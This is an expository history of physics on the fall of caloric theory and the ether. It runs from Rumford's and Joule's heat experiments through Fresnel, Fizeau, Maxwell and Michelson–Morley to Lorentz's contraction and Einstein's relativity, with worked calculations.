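Boring might release heat because metal holds less of it once cut into chips. To test this, Rumford dropped equal weights of chips and thin sawn strips, both at 210 °F, into equal amounts of water at 59½ °F. The water rose to 63 °F each time, so chips and strips had the same specific heat. He then had horses turn a 113-pound brass cylinder against a blunt steel borer, which pressed on it with about 10,000 pounds of force. In half an hour the cylinder warmed from 60 to 130 °F, while the borer scraped off less than two ounces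 of metal dust. Keeping air away from the rubbing surfaces made no difference.

Finally he enclosed the cylinder in a box with about 19 pounds of cold water. After two and a half hours the water boiled. Rumford calculated that friction had produced heat faster than nine moderate-sized wax candles burning together. Because the supply of heat seemed "inexhaustible", he argued that heat could not be a material substance, and he could not conceive of it as anything but motion.

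Caloric theorists had replies. The test with the chips counted against the view that a body's store of heat depends on its specific heat, but Lavoisier's combined caloric might leave the metal without changing its specific heat. Two and a half hours of rubbing showed that the store was large, but a defender could say that it would eventually run out. Carnot treated friction as another way of disturbing the balance of caloric.

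Rumford also had no theory to replace caloric. He said he was very far from knowing how the motion arises or spreads, and he did not work out how much heat a given amount of work produces, though he had almost everything he needed to do so. He remarked that one horse could have turned the machine. If that horse did 33,000 foot-pounds of work a minute, the standard figure for one horsepower, his results imply that it takes about 1,030 foot-pounds to warm a pound of water by 1 °F. (A foot-pound is the work needed to lift a pound by one foot.) The true figure is about 778.

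### Joule's measurements

James Prescott Joule supplied that number in the 1840s. He let weights fall on cords that ran over pulleys and turned a paddle wheel in a can of water. He calculated the work from the weights and the distance they fell, and determined the heat with a sensitive thermometer. In *On the Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*, he reported in 1845 that warming a pound of water by 1 °F took as much work as an 890-pound weight does in falling one foot. With better apparatus he reduced this to 772.69 in 1849, and in 1878 he got 772.55, according to the 1897 *Bakerian lecture* to the Royal Society.

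Joule also measured the heat from friction in mercury and between pieces of cast iron, and the values were within half a per cent of the one for water. Anyone who thought friction squeezes caloric out of matter would have had to explain why three such different materials release it in the same proportion to the work. If work turns into heat, the values should agree. This is a much better argument than Rumford's, because it doesn't depend on whether the supply of heat would have run out.

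Laplace's explanation of the speed of sound survived the abandonment of caloric theory. In 1847 Joule used his mechanical equivalent of heat to calculate how much compression warms air, and announced that the result fully confirmed Laplace. Modern physicists attribute the warming to the work of compression becoming heat rather than to latent caloric reappearing, as Laplace did, but they multiply Newton's speed by the same factor.

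### Carnot's result without caloric

Joule's work seemed to force physicists to choose between him and Carnot. If an engine turns heat into work, less heat must reach the condenser than left the boiler, but Carnot's proof assumed that the two amounts are equal. William Thomson knew of Joule's experiments when he published an account of Carnot's theory in 1849, but he still assumed that heat is conserved. In 1850 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius saw that Carnot's claim that an engine must pass heat from a hot body to a cold one to do work could be separated from his claim that no heat disappears on the way. Joule had refuted only the second claim, so Clausius dropped it and kept the first. Thomson did the same in 1851.

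An ideal engine working between boiling water at 373 K and melting ice at 273 K shows the difference. (Kelvins are degrees Celsius counted from absolute zero.) The fraction of the heat that it turns into work is

$$\frac{W}{Q} = 1 - \frac{273}{373} \approx 0.27.$$

For every 100 joules of heat the engine takes from the hot body, it turns about 27 into work and passes the other 73 to the cold body. In Carnot's 1824 theory, all 100 joules reach the cold body, and the work comes from the heat's fall in temperature.

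Clausius also had to repair Carnot's proof. Suppose a better engine turns 30 per cent of its heat into work. It takes 90 joules from the hot body, does 27 joules of work and rejects 63 to the cold body. Those 27 joules are enough to run Carnot's engine backwards, which takes 73 joules from the cold body and delivers 100 to the hot one. The pair has created no energy, so the conservation of energy doesn't rule it out, and Carnot's appeal to perpetual motion no longer works. But the two engines have moved 10 joules from cold to hot with no other effect. Clausius ruled this out with a new principle, that heat never passes from a colder body to a hotter one unless some other change accompanies it. This is one form of the second law of thermodynamics, and Carnot's conclusion follows from it.

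The corrected theory also explains why the old one had worked so well. When heat falls by one degree near the freezing point, an ideal engine turns only about 1/273 of it into work. Carnot's numerical tests used falls of one degree, and James Thomson's prediction concerned a much smaller one, so assuming that no heat disappears had almost no effect on either.

Carnot had doubts about his starting point, writing in 1824 that the prevailing theory of heat did not seem to be "of unquestionable solidity". Notes left unpublished at his death in 1832 show that he had come to think of heat as a form of motion. They also contain an estimate of its equivalent in work, 370 kilogram-metres per kilocalorie, about 13 per cent below the modern value.

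## Why physicists believed in the ether

When physicists gave up caloric around 1850, their confidence in the ether was still growing. The main argument for the ether was also tighter than the ones for phlogiston and caloric. Stahl could only say that phlogiston explained burning better than anything else he knew of, but a believer in the ether could offer something close to a proof:

1. Light shows interference, which means that two beams can combine to make darkness.
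2. Anything that interferes in this way is a wave.
3. Every wave is a disturbance of some medium.
4. Light crosses space that contains no ordinary matter.
5. Therefore that space contains a medium that is not ordinary matter.

If the four premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. Physicists still accept that light interferes, travels as a wave and crosses space empty of matter. They now reject the premise that every wave needs a medium, which few people in the nineteenth century thought to question.

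### From interference to a medium

In *Ether*, an article for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in the 1870s, the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell reasoned about the nature of light from an interference experiment. An experimenter splits a beam of light, sends the two halves along different paths and brings them together on a screen. Either half alone lights up the screen, but together they leave parts of it dark. Two bodies cannot annihilate each other, so light is not a substance. Equal and opposite movements can cancel, however, so light could be a process that has opposite phases in the two beams. The screen is dark wherever the paths differ by an odd number of half wavelengths. Where the paths are equal, the movements add up and the screen is four times as bright as it would be under one beam.

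The wavelength was something anybody could measure. William Thomson, in *Wave Theory Of Light*, a lecture he gave in Philadelphia in 1884, did it in front of his audience. He looked at a yellow sodium flame through a piece of glass ruled with 400 fine lines to the centimetre, which made copies of the flame appear on either side of it. He had put two marks ten inches apart behind the flame, and he walked backwards until the first copy lined up with the outer mark. This happened at about 420 inches, so the wavelength was 10/420 of the distance between the lines:

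$$\lambda \approx \frac{10}{420} \times \frac{1}{400} \text{ cm} \approx \frac{1}{16{,}800} \text{ cm}$$

The accepted value was about 1/17,000 of a centimetre.

Maxwell summed up what interference reveals in one formula,

$$u = A\cos(nt - px + \alpha)$$

where $u$ is the state of the process at time $t$ and distance $x$ along the ray, $A$ is its greatest size, $n$ and $p$ fix how quickly it repeats in time and in space, and $\alpha$ fixes its starting point. He was clear that this leaves open what $u$ measures. It might be a displacement, a rotation or an electrical disturbance. Nothing in the formula requires a substance either. Maxwell brought that in separately, by saying that quantities with a reversible sign are measures "always of processes taking place in a substance". He gave one example, the displacement of something to one side or the other, and moved on.

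Physicists had good reasons to think that light needed a medium. Sound travels through air, ripples through water and earthquakes through rock, and a bell in a glass jar falls silent when someone pumps out the air. The physicist John Tyndall wrote in *Fragments of Science* that the study of sound in air had led people to the idea of light in the ether, and that the proofs of the ether were "almost as cogent" as those of the atmosphere. According to Smythe's *Ether hypothesis*, Maxwell and his contemporaries found it inconceivable that a wave could travel through empty space.

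Energy gave physicists a better reason than analogy to believe in the ether. Sunlight warms the ground, so it carries energy, and for the roughly eight minutes of its journey that energy is in neither the sun nor the earth. Physicists knew of two kinds of mechanical energy, the energy of motion and the energy stored in a strained body such as a stretched spring, and both need something that moves or is strained. Particles of light could have carried the energy, but interference seemed to have ruled them out. Maxwell therefore placed the energy in the ether, half as motion and half as strain.

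Physicists today believe that no ether is needed, because energy can exist in a field that is not the state of any material thing. Michael Faraday proposed an early form of this idea in 1846, when he suggested that light might be a vibration of the lines of force that connect bodies. But he offered this as speculation, without any mathematics, and it persuaded few people.

The medium that carried light could not be ordinary matter. Maxwell pointed out that sound crosses air about a million times more slowly than light, and that vibrations also travel through glass far too slowly to be light. The ether therefore had to fill glass and air as well as the space between the stars.

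These physicists did not accept invisible fluids uncritically. Maxwell mocked the earlier ethers invented to carry the planets, electricity and bodily sensations, until "all space had been filled three or four times over". He thought these excesses explained why sober people, down to John Stuart Mill, had a horror of ethers. In his view, the ether of light had survived because each new discovery about radiation had added to the evidence for it.

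### The bright spot

The French engineer Augustin-Jean Fresnel gave the wave theory its first great success. Light spreads slightly when it passes an edge, an effect called diffraction, and forms bright and dark bands around the shadow. Fresnel explained the bands by treating every point of an advancing wave as the source of a small wave. To find the brightness at any place, he added up the small waves arriving there, allowing for the lengths of their paths. He submitted this theory to a French Academy of Sciences competition in 1818.

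One of the judges, the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, believed that light consists of particles. He applied Fresnel's method to the shadow of a small round disc and deduced that the centre of the shadow should be as bright as if the disc were not there, which seemed absurd. Another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment with a metal disc two millimetres wide and saw the bright spot, and Fresnel won the prize.

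The spot appears because every point on the rim of the disc is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so the small waves from the rim arrive there in step. Suppose the disc is two millimetres wide, the light comes from far away and the screen is a metre behind the disc. Half a millimetre from the centre of the shadow, the paths from different parts of the rim differ by up to a thousandth of a millimetre. That is nearly two wavelengths of yellow light, so many of the waves cancel.

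The philosopher Larry Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, wrote of this prediction that "if that does not count as empirical success, nothing does!" He credited it to Fresnel alone, but Poisson's part makes the case more impressive. Fresnel had not built his theory to produce the spot, and Poisson, who deduced it, expected it to count against Fresnel. The prediction was not novel in the strictest sense, because two observers had seen such a spot early in the eighteenth century, but Fresnel and Poisson seem not to have known of their reports. The case is a weaker test of the ether, because Poisson's deduction uses the lengths of the waves' paths and the way waves add and cancel, but no facts about what they travel through.

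### Fresnel's partial drag

Fresnel's other famous prediction did depend on an idea about the ether. A prism bends light because light travels more slowly in glass. If the earth carries the prism through the ether at 30 kilometres a second, starlight should meet the glass at a speed that depends on the star's direction, and the prism should bend it by different amounts. Arago looked for this difference in 1810 and found none.

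In 1818 Fresnel explained this result by supposing that a moving body drags some ether along with it. Let $n$ be the refractive index of glass, which is the number of times more slowly light travels in it than in empty space. Waves travel more slowly in a denser medium, and if its stiffness stays the same their speed falls as the square root of its density. The ether inside glass must then be $n^2$ times as dense as the ether outside. Fresnel assumed that when the glass moves at speed $v$, it carries only the excess, $n^2 - 1$ parts out of $n^2$, and leaves the remaining part at rest. The average speed of the ether in the glass is therefore

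$$\frac{n^2 - 1}{n^2}\,v = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\right)v$$

and Fresnel took this to be the speed that the light gains. For water, where $n$ is about 1.333, light should gain 0.44 of the water's speed. For air, where $n$ is about 1.0003, it should gain less than a thousandth.

In 1851, Hippolyte Fizeau reported a test of this formula in *The Hypotheses Relating to the Luminous Æther*. He sent two beams of sunlight through two parallel glass tubes, each about a metre and a half long, in which water flowed in opposite directions at 7 metres a second. A mirror at the far end sent each beam back through the other tube, so one beam always travelled with the water and the other always against it. Since both beams passed through both tubes, any difference in temperature or pressure between the tubes affected them equally. The beams then met and formed interference bands. If moving water changes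 the speed of light, the bands should shift when the water starts to flow, and shift twice as far when the flow reverses.

Fresnel's formula predicted that the moving water would change the speed of light in Fizeau's experiment by only about 3 metres a second, out of about 225 million. But interference bands reveal differences far smaller than a wavelength, so Fizeau could compare his readings with three hypotheses. The figures give the shift when the flow was reversed, as a fraction of the width of one band.

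| | Water at 7 m/s | Air at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ether stays at rest | 0 | 0 |
| Ether moves fully with the body | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Fresnel's partial drag | 0.40 | 0.000465 |
| Fizeau's observation | 0.46 | no visible shift |

Fizeau's fuller account, *On the Effect of the Motion of a Body upon the Velocity*, lists nineteen readings for the shift from still to flowing water, ranging from 0.167 to 0.307 of a band with a mean of 0.23. Fresnel's formula predicts 0.20 for this shift, while full drag predicts 0.46, well above every reading. Fizeau varied the magnification, the speed of the water and the divisions on his scale so that he could not predict a reading and be biased by what he expected. He thought the mean exceeded Fresnel's prediction because the light passed down the middle of the tube, where water flows fastest, and he had only been able to measure the water's average speed.

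This was a strong result because Fresnel had designed his formula to explain why the earth's motion does not affect a prism, yet more than thirty years later it gave nearly the right figure for flowing water. Fizeau cautiously concluded that his experiment seemed to require adopting Fresnel's hypothesis, "or at least the law". He thought the idea of a body carrying part of its ether was so extraordinary that it needed further proof. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley, who repeated the experiment, were more confident, and wrote in *On the relative motion of the earth and the luminiferous æther* (1887) that the hypothesis "must be considered as fully proved".

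Fizeau was right to be cautious, because the refractive index of glass differs from one colour to another. On Fresnel's account, one piece of glass would therefore have to drag different amounts of ether for red light and for blue. The formula outlasted this explanation, and in 1907 Max von Laue derived it from Einstein's theory of relativity, without any ether.

### One medium for light and electricity

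Until the 1860s, the ether's only well-established role was to carry light. Faraday, who was never sure that the ether existed, had remarked that if it did, it ought to have other uses and might transmit magnetic force. Maxwell worked this idea out mathematically.

He imagined the medium as a mass of tiny spinning vortices made of an elastic material, with layers of small rolling particles between them that stood for electricity. He then asked how fast a sideways disturbance would travel through the elastic material. In an elastic solid the speed is the square root of the rigidity divided by the density, much as the speed of sound in air is the square root of $dp/d\rho$. Maxwell could get the corresponding quantities for his medium from electrical measurements. In modern notation his result is

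$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_0\mu_0}}$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ comes from the force between electric charges at rest and $\mu_0$ from the force between currents.

In 1856, Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch measured a quantity of charge in two ways: by the force it exerted at rest and by its magnetic effect as it flowed through a coil. Comparing the two measurements gives a speed, which came to about 310,700 kilometres a second. Fizeau had measured the speed of light in 1849 as about 314,900 kilometres a second. The two figures differ by 1.3 per cent, although the electrical experiment did not involve light. From this agreement, Maxwell concluded that light consists of waves in the same medium that produces electric and magnetic forces.

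Such close agreement was partly luck, because both figures were higher than the modern value of 299,792 kilometres a second. But the optical and electrical values still agreed when the measurements improved. In his later encyclopaedia article, Maxwell quoted a new optical value of 300,400 kilometres a second and noted that the electrical values differed from the optical ones by no more than they differed among themselves.

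His theory also implied that the square of a non-magnetic material's refractive index should equal a number that describes how the material responds to electric force. Ludwig Boltzmann found that this holds very accurately for gases. In sulphur crystals, which behave differently along three directions, he measured electrical values of 4.773, 3.970 and 3.811. The squared refractive indices were 4.576, 3.886 and 3.591, a difference of between 2 and 6 per cent. The agreement was worse for other solids and liquids, which Maxwell attributed to electrical experiments being slow compared with the vibrations of light.

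Between 1887 and 1889 the German physicist Heinrich Hertz produced electromagnetic waves. He made sparks jump between two conductors and detected smaller sparks in a separate loop of wire across the room. The waves that travelled between them, now called radio waves, were metres long, but he could reflect, refract and polarise them, and they interfered as light does. Most physicists took his experiments as proof that a single ether carried both light and electric forces.

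The best evidence for the ether was that two lines of research, using different instruments, had arrived at the same medium. The same kind of agreement convinces scientists today that other unobservable things exist. But the evidence supported Maxwell's equations more directly than the vortices from which he first derived them. In an 1864 paper, he derived the same wave speed without describing the vortices, though he still assumed a medium.

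### A solid that planets pass through

Polarisation left physicists unable to say what kind of material the ether could be. In Philadelphia, Thomson showed his audience two plates of the crystal tourmaline that let light through when held one way but blocked it when he turned one of them through a quarter circle. Sound could not behave like this, because air in a sound wave moves back and forth along the line of travel, and turning something about that line makes no difference. The vibrations of light must therefore be transverse, going from side to side across the ray like the movements of a shaken rope. Interference experiments support this conclusion, since two beams polarised in the same plane produce dark bands, but the bands disappear if the planes are at right angles.

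A transverse wave needs a medium that springs back when one layer slides past the next. Solids do this, but ordinary liquids and gases do not. Maxwell noted that in a gas a transverse wave would shrink to less than a five-hundredth of its size within a single wavelength. So the ether had to be like a solid, yet the planets move through it, in Thomson's words, "with the greatest ease".

Maxwell estimated how stiff this solid would have to be. From the heat that sunlight delivers and the speed of light, he calculated that light near the sun's surface must store about 0.19 joules in every cubic metre of ether. A wave's energy depends on the density of the medium and how far the medium swings, and Maxwell followed Thomson in assuming that the ether swings by at most a hundredth of a wavelength. With his arithmetic corrected by a later editor, this gives a density about a million million million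 times less than water's and a rigidity of about 97 pascals, compared with about 80 billion pascals for steel.

On these figures the ether was softer than most jellies, though people often say it had to be far more rigid than steel. It was stiff only relative to its density, with a ratio of rigidity to density about nine billion times that of steel. A ball of it as big as the earth would have a mass of some 1,200 tonnes. These are minimum figures, since a swing ten times smaller would make both the density and the rigidity a hundred times greater. They make it easier to see how planets might keep moving through the ether, but they don't explain how a solid could part in front of a planet and close behind it.

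Thomson's answer was to compare the ether to shoemakers' wax, which shatters when struck but flows when left alone, so that over a long time bullets sink through a slab of it and corks rise. Light shakes the ether hundreds of trillions of times a second, whereas a planet pushes it aside over minutes, so the ether might behave as a solid towards light and as a liquid towards planets. But a material that flows like wax also absorbs vibrations and turns them into heat, and Maxwell had pointed out that the ether carries light over very great distances without noticeable loss.

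He listed three further problems with the theory that the ether is an elastic solid. Such a solid should carry compression waves as well as transverse ones, but nobody had seen any optical effect of compression waves, so theorists had to assume that the ether cannot be compressed. The reflection of light suggested that the ether vibrates at right angles to the plane of polarisation, while the splitting of a beam in two by crystals suggested that it vibrates within that plane. Theorists also had to choose the ether's elastic properties in a highly artificial way to get the right speeds of light in crystals.

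Maxwell's theory removed all three difficulties, because the quantity that varies in it is electric and need not obey the rules for an elastic solid. But he still wanted a mechanical account of the medium, which raised another problem. Faraday had found that a magnet can rotate the plane of polarised light, and Thomson had argued from this that something in the medium rotates. Maxwell inferred that the ether in a magnetic field is full of tiny vortices, which must keep spinning for as long as a steel magnet keeps its magnetism. He admitted that nobody had invented a theory of the ether in which the vortices could do this without gradually losing their energy as heat.

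### How sure they were

None of this made Maxwell doubt that the ether existed. He wrote that "there can be no doubt that the interplanetary and interstellar spaces are not empty", and that they contain a material substance, probably the most uniform body we know of. He considered the ether's existence settled and only its structure an open question. That is often a sensible attitude. Chemists, for example, were right to believe in atoms long before anyone knew what was inside them. But the difficulties about the ether's structure were partly a sign that it did not exist.

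Thomson went further and told his audience that the ether was "the only substance we are confident of in dynamics". When he suggested that comets and electric sparks might crack the ether, he called the idea hardly more than a vague scientific dream. But he counted the ether itself, an elastic solid that was very rigid for its density, as a reality of science. *The Ether and Ponderable Matter*, a popular history written about thirty years after Maxwell's article, reported that the leading physicists of its day accepted his verdict "without exception". In 1909 J. J. Thomson, who had argued so well for the electron, still said that the ether was as essential to us as the air we breathe.

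Laudan adds that Maxwell considered the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Laudan gives no reference for this, and it does not appear in Maxwell's encyclopaedia article, though Maxwell may have said it elsewhere. In the article, Maxwell says that there is no doubt about the ether, but he doesn't rank it above other unobservable things. William Thomson's remark in Philadelphia is closer to the claim that Laudan attributes to Maxwell.

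## The Michelson–Morley experiment and the abandonment of the ether

If a stationary ether fills space, the earth moves through it at about 30 kilometres a second, and an ether wind should blow through every laboratory. Light should then travel at slightly different speeds in different directions, as sound does on a windy day. The wind's speed, $v$, would be about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, $c$. Physicists had looked for effects proportional to $v/c$ since Arago's prism experiment and found none, but Fresnel's partial drag explained why those effects cancel.

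That left effects proportional to $(v/c)^2$, or one part in a hundred million. In a letter that *Nature* published shortly after his death in 1879, Maxwell noted that every measurement of light's speed on earth sends the light out and back, so the light loses on one leg nearly all the time it gains on the other. He thought the remainder was far too small to measure, but the American physicist Albert Michelson believed he could measure it.

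### The expected effect

Michelson's instrument, the interferometer, uses a glass plate to split a beam of light in two. The two beams travel at right angles to each other along arms of equal length, reflect off mirrors and return to the plate, where they combine to form an interference pattern of bands called fringes. If one beam falls behind the other by a whole wavelength, the pattern moves sideways by one fringe.

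A rower on a river faces a similar problem. Suppose she rows at 5 kilometres an hour and the river flows at 3. If she goes one kilometre downstream and back, she travels at 8 kilometres an hour one way and 2 the other, so the trip takes 37.5 minutes. To go straight across a river one kilometre wide, she has to point the boat partly upstream, which cuts her speed across to 4 kilometres an hour, so crossing and returning takes 30 minutes. Either trip would take 24 minutes in still water, so the current slows both, but it slows the trip along the river more.

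The same reasoning applies to light in an arm of length $L$. If the arm points along the ether wind, the round trip takes

$$t_{\text{along}} = \frac{L}{c-v} + \frac{L}{c+v} = \frac{2L}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{1 - v^2/c^2}$$

If the arm points across the wind, Pythagoras's theorem gives the light an effective speed of $\sqrt{c^2 - v^2}$, and the round trip takes

$$t_{\text{across}} = \frac{2L}{\sqrt{c^2-v^2}} = \frac{2L}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

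When $v$ is much smaller than $c$, the wind lengthens the first time by a fraction $v^2/c^2$ and the second by half as much. The difference is therefore

$$t_{\text{along}} - t_{\text{across}} \approx \frac{L}{c}\cdot\frac{v^2}{c^2}$$

and in that time light travels a distance $Lv^2/c^2$. Nobody can see this lag directly, because nobody can stop the earth to find out where the fringes would be without it. But if the experimenter turns the instrument through a right angle, the arms change places, and the beam that was behind is now ahead by the same distance. The fringes should move by twice the lag, which as a fraction of the distance between fringes is

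$$N = \frac{2L}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{v^2}{c^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. For an arm of 11 metres, a wind of 30 kilometres a second and light of about 550 nanometres, this gives

$$N = \frac{2 \times 11}{550 \times 10^{-9}} \times \left(10^{-4}\right)^2 = 0.4$$

### Michelson's trial of 1881

Michelson first tried the experiment in Germany with money from Alexander Graham Bell. His instrument had brass arms a little over a metre long. Vibrations in Berlin made it almost unusable, so he moved it to a cellar at the observatory in Potsdam, where the interference fringes still disappeared if someone stamped on the pavement 100 metres away. A temperature difference of a hundredth of a degree between the arms would also shift the fringes three times as far as the ether wind was expected to.

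In *The Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1881), Michelson calculated that the earth's orbital motion should shift the fringes by 0.08 of the distance between them. He could judge their position only to about a twelfth of that distance, so he averaged many readings. The average shift was 0.022 where he expected the effect and 0.034 in a comparison that should have given no shift. He reasonably attributed both to error and concluded that the hypothesis of a stationary ether was wrong.

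Michelson's calculation wrongly assumed that the wind does not delay the beam travelling across it, which is like assuming that the rower crosses the river and returns in 24 minutes instead of 30. Alfred Potier pointed out the mistake in Paris that winter, and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz analysed it in detail in 1886. The correct prediction was only 0.04 of a fringe. With errors of 0.02 or 0.03, Michelson could not rule that out with any confidence.

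### The experiment of 1887

Michelson tried again in Cleveland with the chemist Edward Morley. They mounted the optical parts on a block of stone 1.5 metres square and 30 centimetres thick, and floated it on mercury so it would turn smoothly after a gentle push. Sets of mirrors at the corners sent each beam back and forth across the stone, which made the arms effectively 11 metres long. Each turn took six minutes, during which the observer noted the position of the fringes at sixteen points. They kept the stone moving because each stop strained the apparatus and disturbed the fringes for at least half a minute.

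Michelson and Morley took readings on four days in July, some near noon and others near six in the evening, for a total of thirty-six turns and less than four hours of observation. The fringes still drifted, and at noon on 8 July they moved by an average of about 0.6 of a fringe per turn, more than the entire expected effect. But the drift was mostly in one direction, while an ether wind should push the fringes back and forth twice per turn, so Michelson and Morley could largely separate the two.

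*On the relative motion of the earth and the luminiferous æther* reported that the shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected 0.4 of a fringe, and probably less than a fortieth. Because the shift depends on the square of the ether wind's speed, the limit on that speed was less strict. The wind was certainly slower than a quarter of the earth's orbital speed, or 7.5 kilometres a second, and probably slower than a sixth, or 5 kilometres a second.

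There was a small chance that the sun's own motion through the ether had cancelled the earth's orbital motion that July. In that case the two motions would add up six months later, producing an ether wind of 60 kilometres a second and a shift of 1.6 fringes. Michelson and Morley planned to repeat the experiment every three months, but moved on to other work and never did. Later experimenters made observations at other times of year and ruled this out.

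Michelson and Morley rejected Fresnel's stationary ether, but not the ether itself. The shift they had predicted depended on several assumptions: that light travels at a fixed speed through an ether, that the ether near the ground does not move with the earth, and that the arms of the instrument stay the same length when it turns. The experiment showed that at least one of these was false. Physicists could keep the ether by giving up one of the other assumptions.

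### An ether that moves with the earth

The simplest explanation of the result was that the earth carries the nearby ether along with it, so there is no wind at ground level. The British physicist George Stokes had proposed this in the 1840s, and Michelson had quoted him with approval in 1881.

The main evidence against the idea that the earth carries the ether along with it was stellar aberration. Just as someone running through vertical rain has to tilt an umbrella forwards, astronomers have to tilt a telescope slightly in the direction of the earth's motion to see a star. The angle is about $v/c$, the earth's speed divided by the speed of light, or 20 seconds of arc. The tilt reverses after six months, when the earth is moving the other way round the sun. If the ether is at rest, the tilt is easy to explain because the telescope moves sideways while the light travels down it. But if the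 telescope carries its ether along, the light inside moves sideways too, and it is no longer obvious why any tilt is needed.

Stokes supposed that the ether is at rest far from the earth and gradually picks up the earth's speed nearer the ground. Light waves passing through this region would turn slightly, and he showed that they would turn by the angle observed in stellar aberration if the ether flows without swirling. Lorentz showed that an incompressible ether cannot flow round the earth without swirling and also stay at rest relative to the ground everywhere. A fluid that flows in this way round a moving ball slides past its sides at up to one and a half times the ball's speed. So Stokes's theory implied an ether wind in at least some places.

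Anyone who accepted the result of Fizeau's experiment also had to explain why the earth should carry all of its surrounding ether when moving air carries almost none. In 1935, Gustaf Hammar tested whether heavier matter might carry the ether. He sent one beam of an interferometer through a thick metal pipe plugged with lead, which should have dragged the ether if anything could, and found no effect.

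### FitzGerald's contraction

The Irish physicist George Francis FitzGerald suggested a different explanation in *The Ether and the Earth's Atmosphere*, a short letter to the journal *Science* in 1889. He wrote that "almost the only hypothesis" that could reconcile the experiments was that bodies change length as they move through the ether. Lorentz had the same idea independently in 1892. FitzGerald did not know whether *Science* had printed his letter, and when Lorentz wrote to him in 1894, he replied that he was fairly sure Lorentz had published first.

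Suppose that an arm pointing along the wind shrinks from $L$ to $L\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}$. Its round trip then takes

$$t_{\text{along}} = \frac{2L\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{1 - v^2/c^2} = \frac{2L}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

which is exactly the time for the arm across the wind. The fringes will not move however the instrument turns. The necessary contraction is tiny, about 55 nanometres in an arm of 11 metres, or 6 centimetres in the diameter of the earth. Nobody could find it with a ruler, because the ruler would shrink in the same proportion.

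Many physicists considered the contraction hypothesis an artificial device to save the ether, which was partly unfair because FitzGerald gave a physical reason for it. Physicists already knew that motion through the ether should alter the electric forces between charged bodies. He suggested that the forces between molecules might change in the same way, so that solid bodies would change size. He also proposed looking for daily and yearly changes in the attraction between charged bodies as the earth's motion through the ether varied.

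But the contraction hypothesis went well beyond what the experiment had shown. Lorentz recognised in 1895 that bodies might instead expand across the wind, or both contract along it and expand across it, because the null result fixes only the ratio of the two lengths. Contraction might also have other detectable effects. Lord Rayleigh in 1902 and D. B. Brace in 1904 tested whether it makes transparent materials split light in two, as some crystals do, and found no such effect. Frederick Trouton and H. R. Noble found in 1903 that a charged capacitor does not turn in the ether wind, though existing theory suggested that it should. Defenders of the ether now had to explain several null results, and contraction alone could not explain them all.

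### Lorentz's undetectable ether

Lorentz had been developing a more general theory since 1892. In it, the ether never moves and has almost no mechanical properties. The electric and magnetic fields are states of this ether, and matter affects them only through the charged particles it contains. The theory yields Fresnel's drag formula even though moving water carries no ether along with it, because the charges in the water change how light travels through it.

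To describe events in a laboratory moving through the ether, Lorentz introduced what he called local time, which varies from place to place. At first he treated it as a mathematical convenience. In 1900 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré explained what it could mean physically. Suppose two observers 300 kilometres apart set their clocks by exchanging light signals, assuming that light takes equally long in both directions. If they are moving through the ether at 30 kilometres a second along the line between them, the assumption is false and their clocks will disagree by about a ten-millionth of a second. But they cannot notice the disagreement, because they will use the same clocks to time any further signals.

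In 1904 Lorentz extended the theory to effects of every order in $v/c$. For a laboratory moving at speed $v$ along the $x$ direction, the equations are

$$x' = \frac{x - vt}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}, \qquad t' = \frac{t - vx/c^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $x$ and $t$ are position and time in the ether, and $x'$ and $t'$ are what the moving observers measure. The equations contain the contraction and the mismatch of distant clocks. They also imply that moving clocks run slow, by about 0.16 seconds a year at the earth's orbital speed.

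In 1932 Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike reported an experiment with an interferometer that had one arm much shorter than the other. If bodies contract but clocks do not slow, the difference between light's travel times along the two arms should vary over the year as the earth's speed through the ether changes. They found no such variation, which counts against contraction alone but agrees with Lorentz's full equations, which also include the slowing of clocks.

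In 1905 Poincaré corrected some errors in Lorentz's 1904 treatment of moving charges and currents. The corrected theory predicts the same observations as Einstein's special relativity. It includes an ether, a true state of rest and a true time, but no experiment can detect any of them, because motion through the ether shortens rulers, slows clocks and alters their synchronization by exactly the amounts that make the motion undetectable.

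### What Einstein changed

In 1905 Albert Einstein derived the same equations from two postulates: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and light in empty space always travels at $c$, however its source moves. These seem to contradict each other, because someone chasing a ray of light should apparently see it moving more slowly than someone standing still does. Einstein removed the contradiction by giving up the assumption that all observers share one time. Two people in relative motion can disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, and neither is wrong. What Lorentz called local time is simply time for the moving observer.

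Suppose two spaceships pass each other, each carrying a metre rule. Lorentz's and Einstein's theories both predict that each crew will find the other's rule short. If one ship is at rest in the ether, Lorentz would say that only the moving ship's rule is really short, and that the moving crew find the other rule short because they are measuring with a shrunken rule and wrongly set clocks. Einstein would say that both crews are right, because length depends on the observer's state of motion. Einstein's view also makes the Michelson–Morley result simple to explain. An observer in the laboratory can treat the instrument as at rest, so both beams travel at $c$ along equal arms and return together.

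The 1887 experiment alone did not force physicists to accept Einstein's second postulate. In 1908 Walther Ritz proposed that light always leaves its source at $c$ relative to that source, like a bullet from a gun. This explains the null result without an ether or any change in our ideas of time. But if a star in a double system emits faster light when it approaches us than when it recedes, the light should arrive out of order and make the star's orbit look distorted. Willem de Sitter pointed out that astronomers see no such distortion. Critics later objected that gas in space might have absorbed and re-emitted the light, but particle accelerator experiments in 1964 and observations of X-rays from double stars in 1977 supported de Sitter's conclusion.

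Einstein (1905) wrote that introducing a luminiferous ether would prove "superfluous", because his theory needed no space at absolute rest. Others had already suggested doing without it. According to an editorial note to *Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* in Einstein's collected papers, Emil Cohn wrote in 1902 that it was enough to suppose that electromagnetic energy can cross space without matter. This answered Maxwell's argument for the ether from the energy of sunlight.

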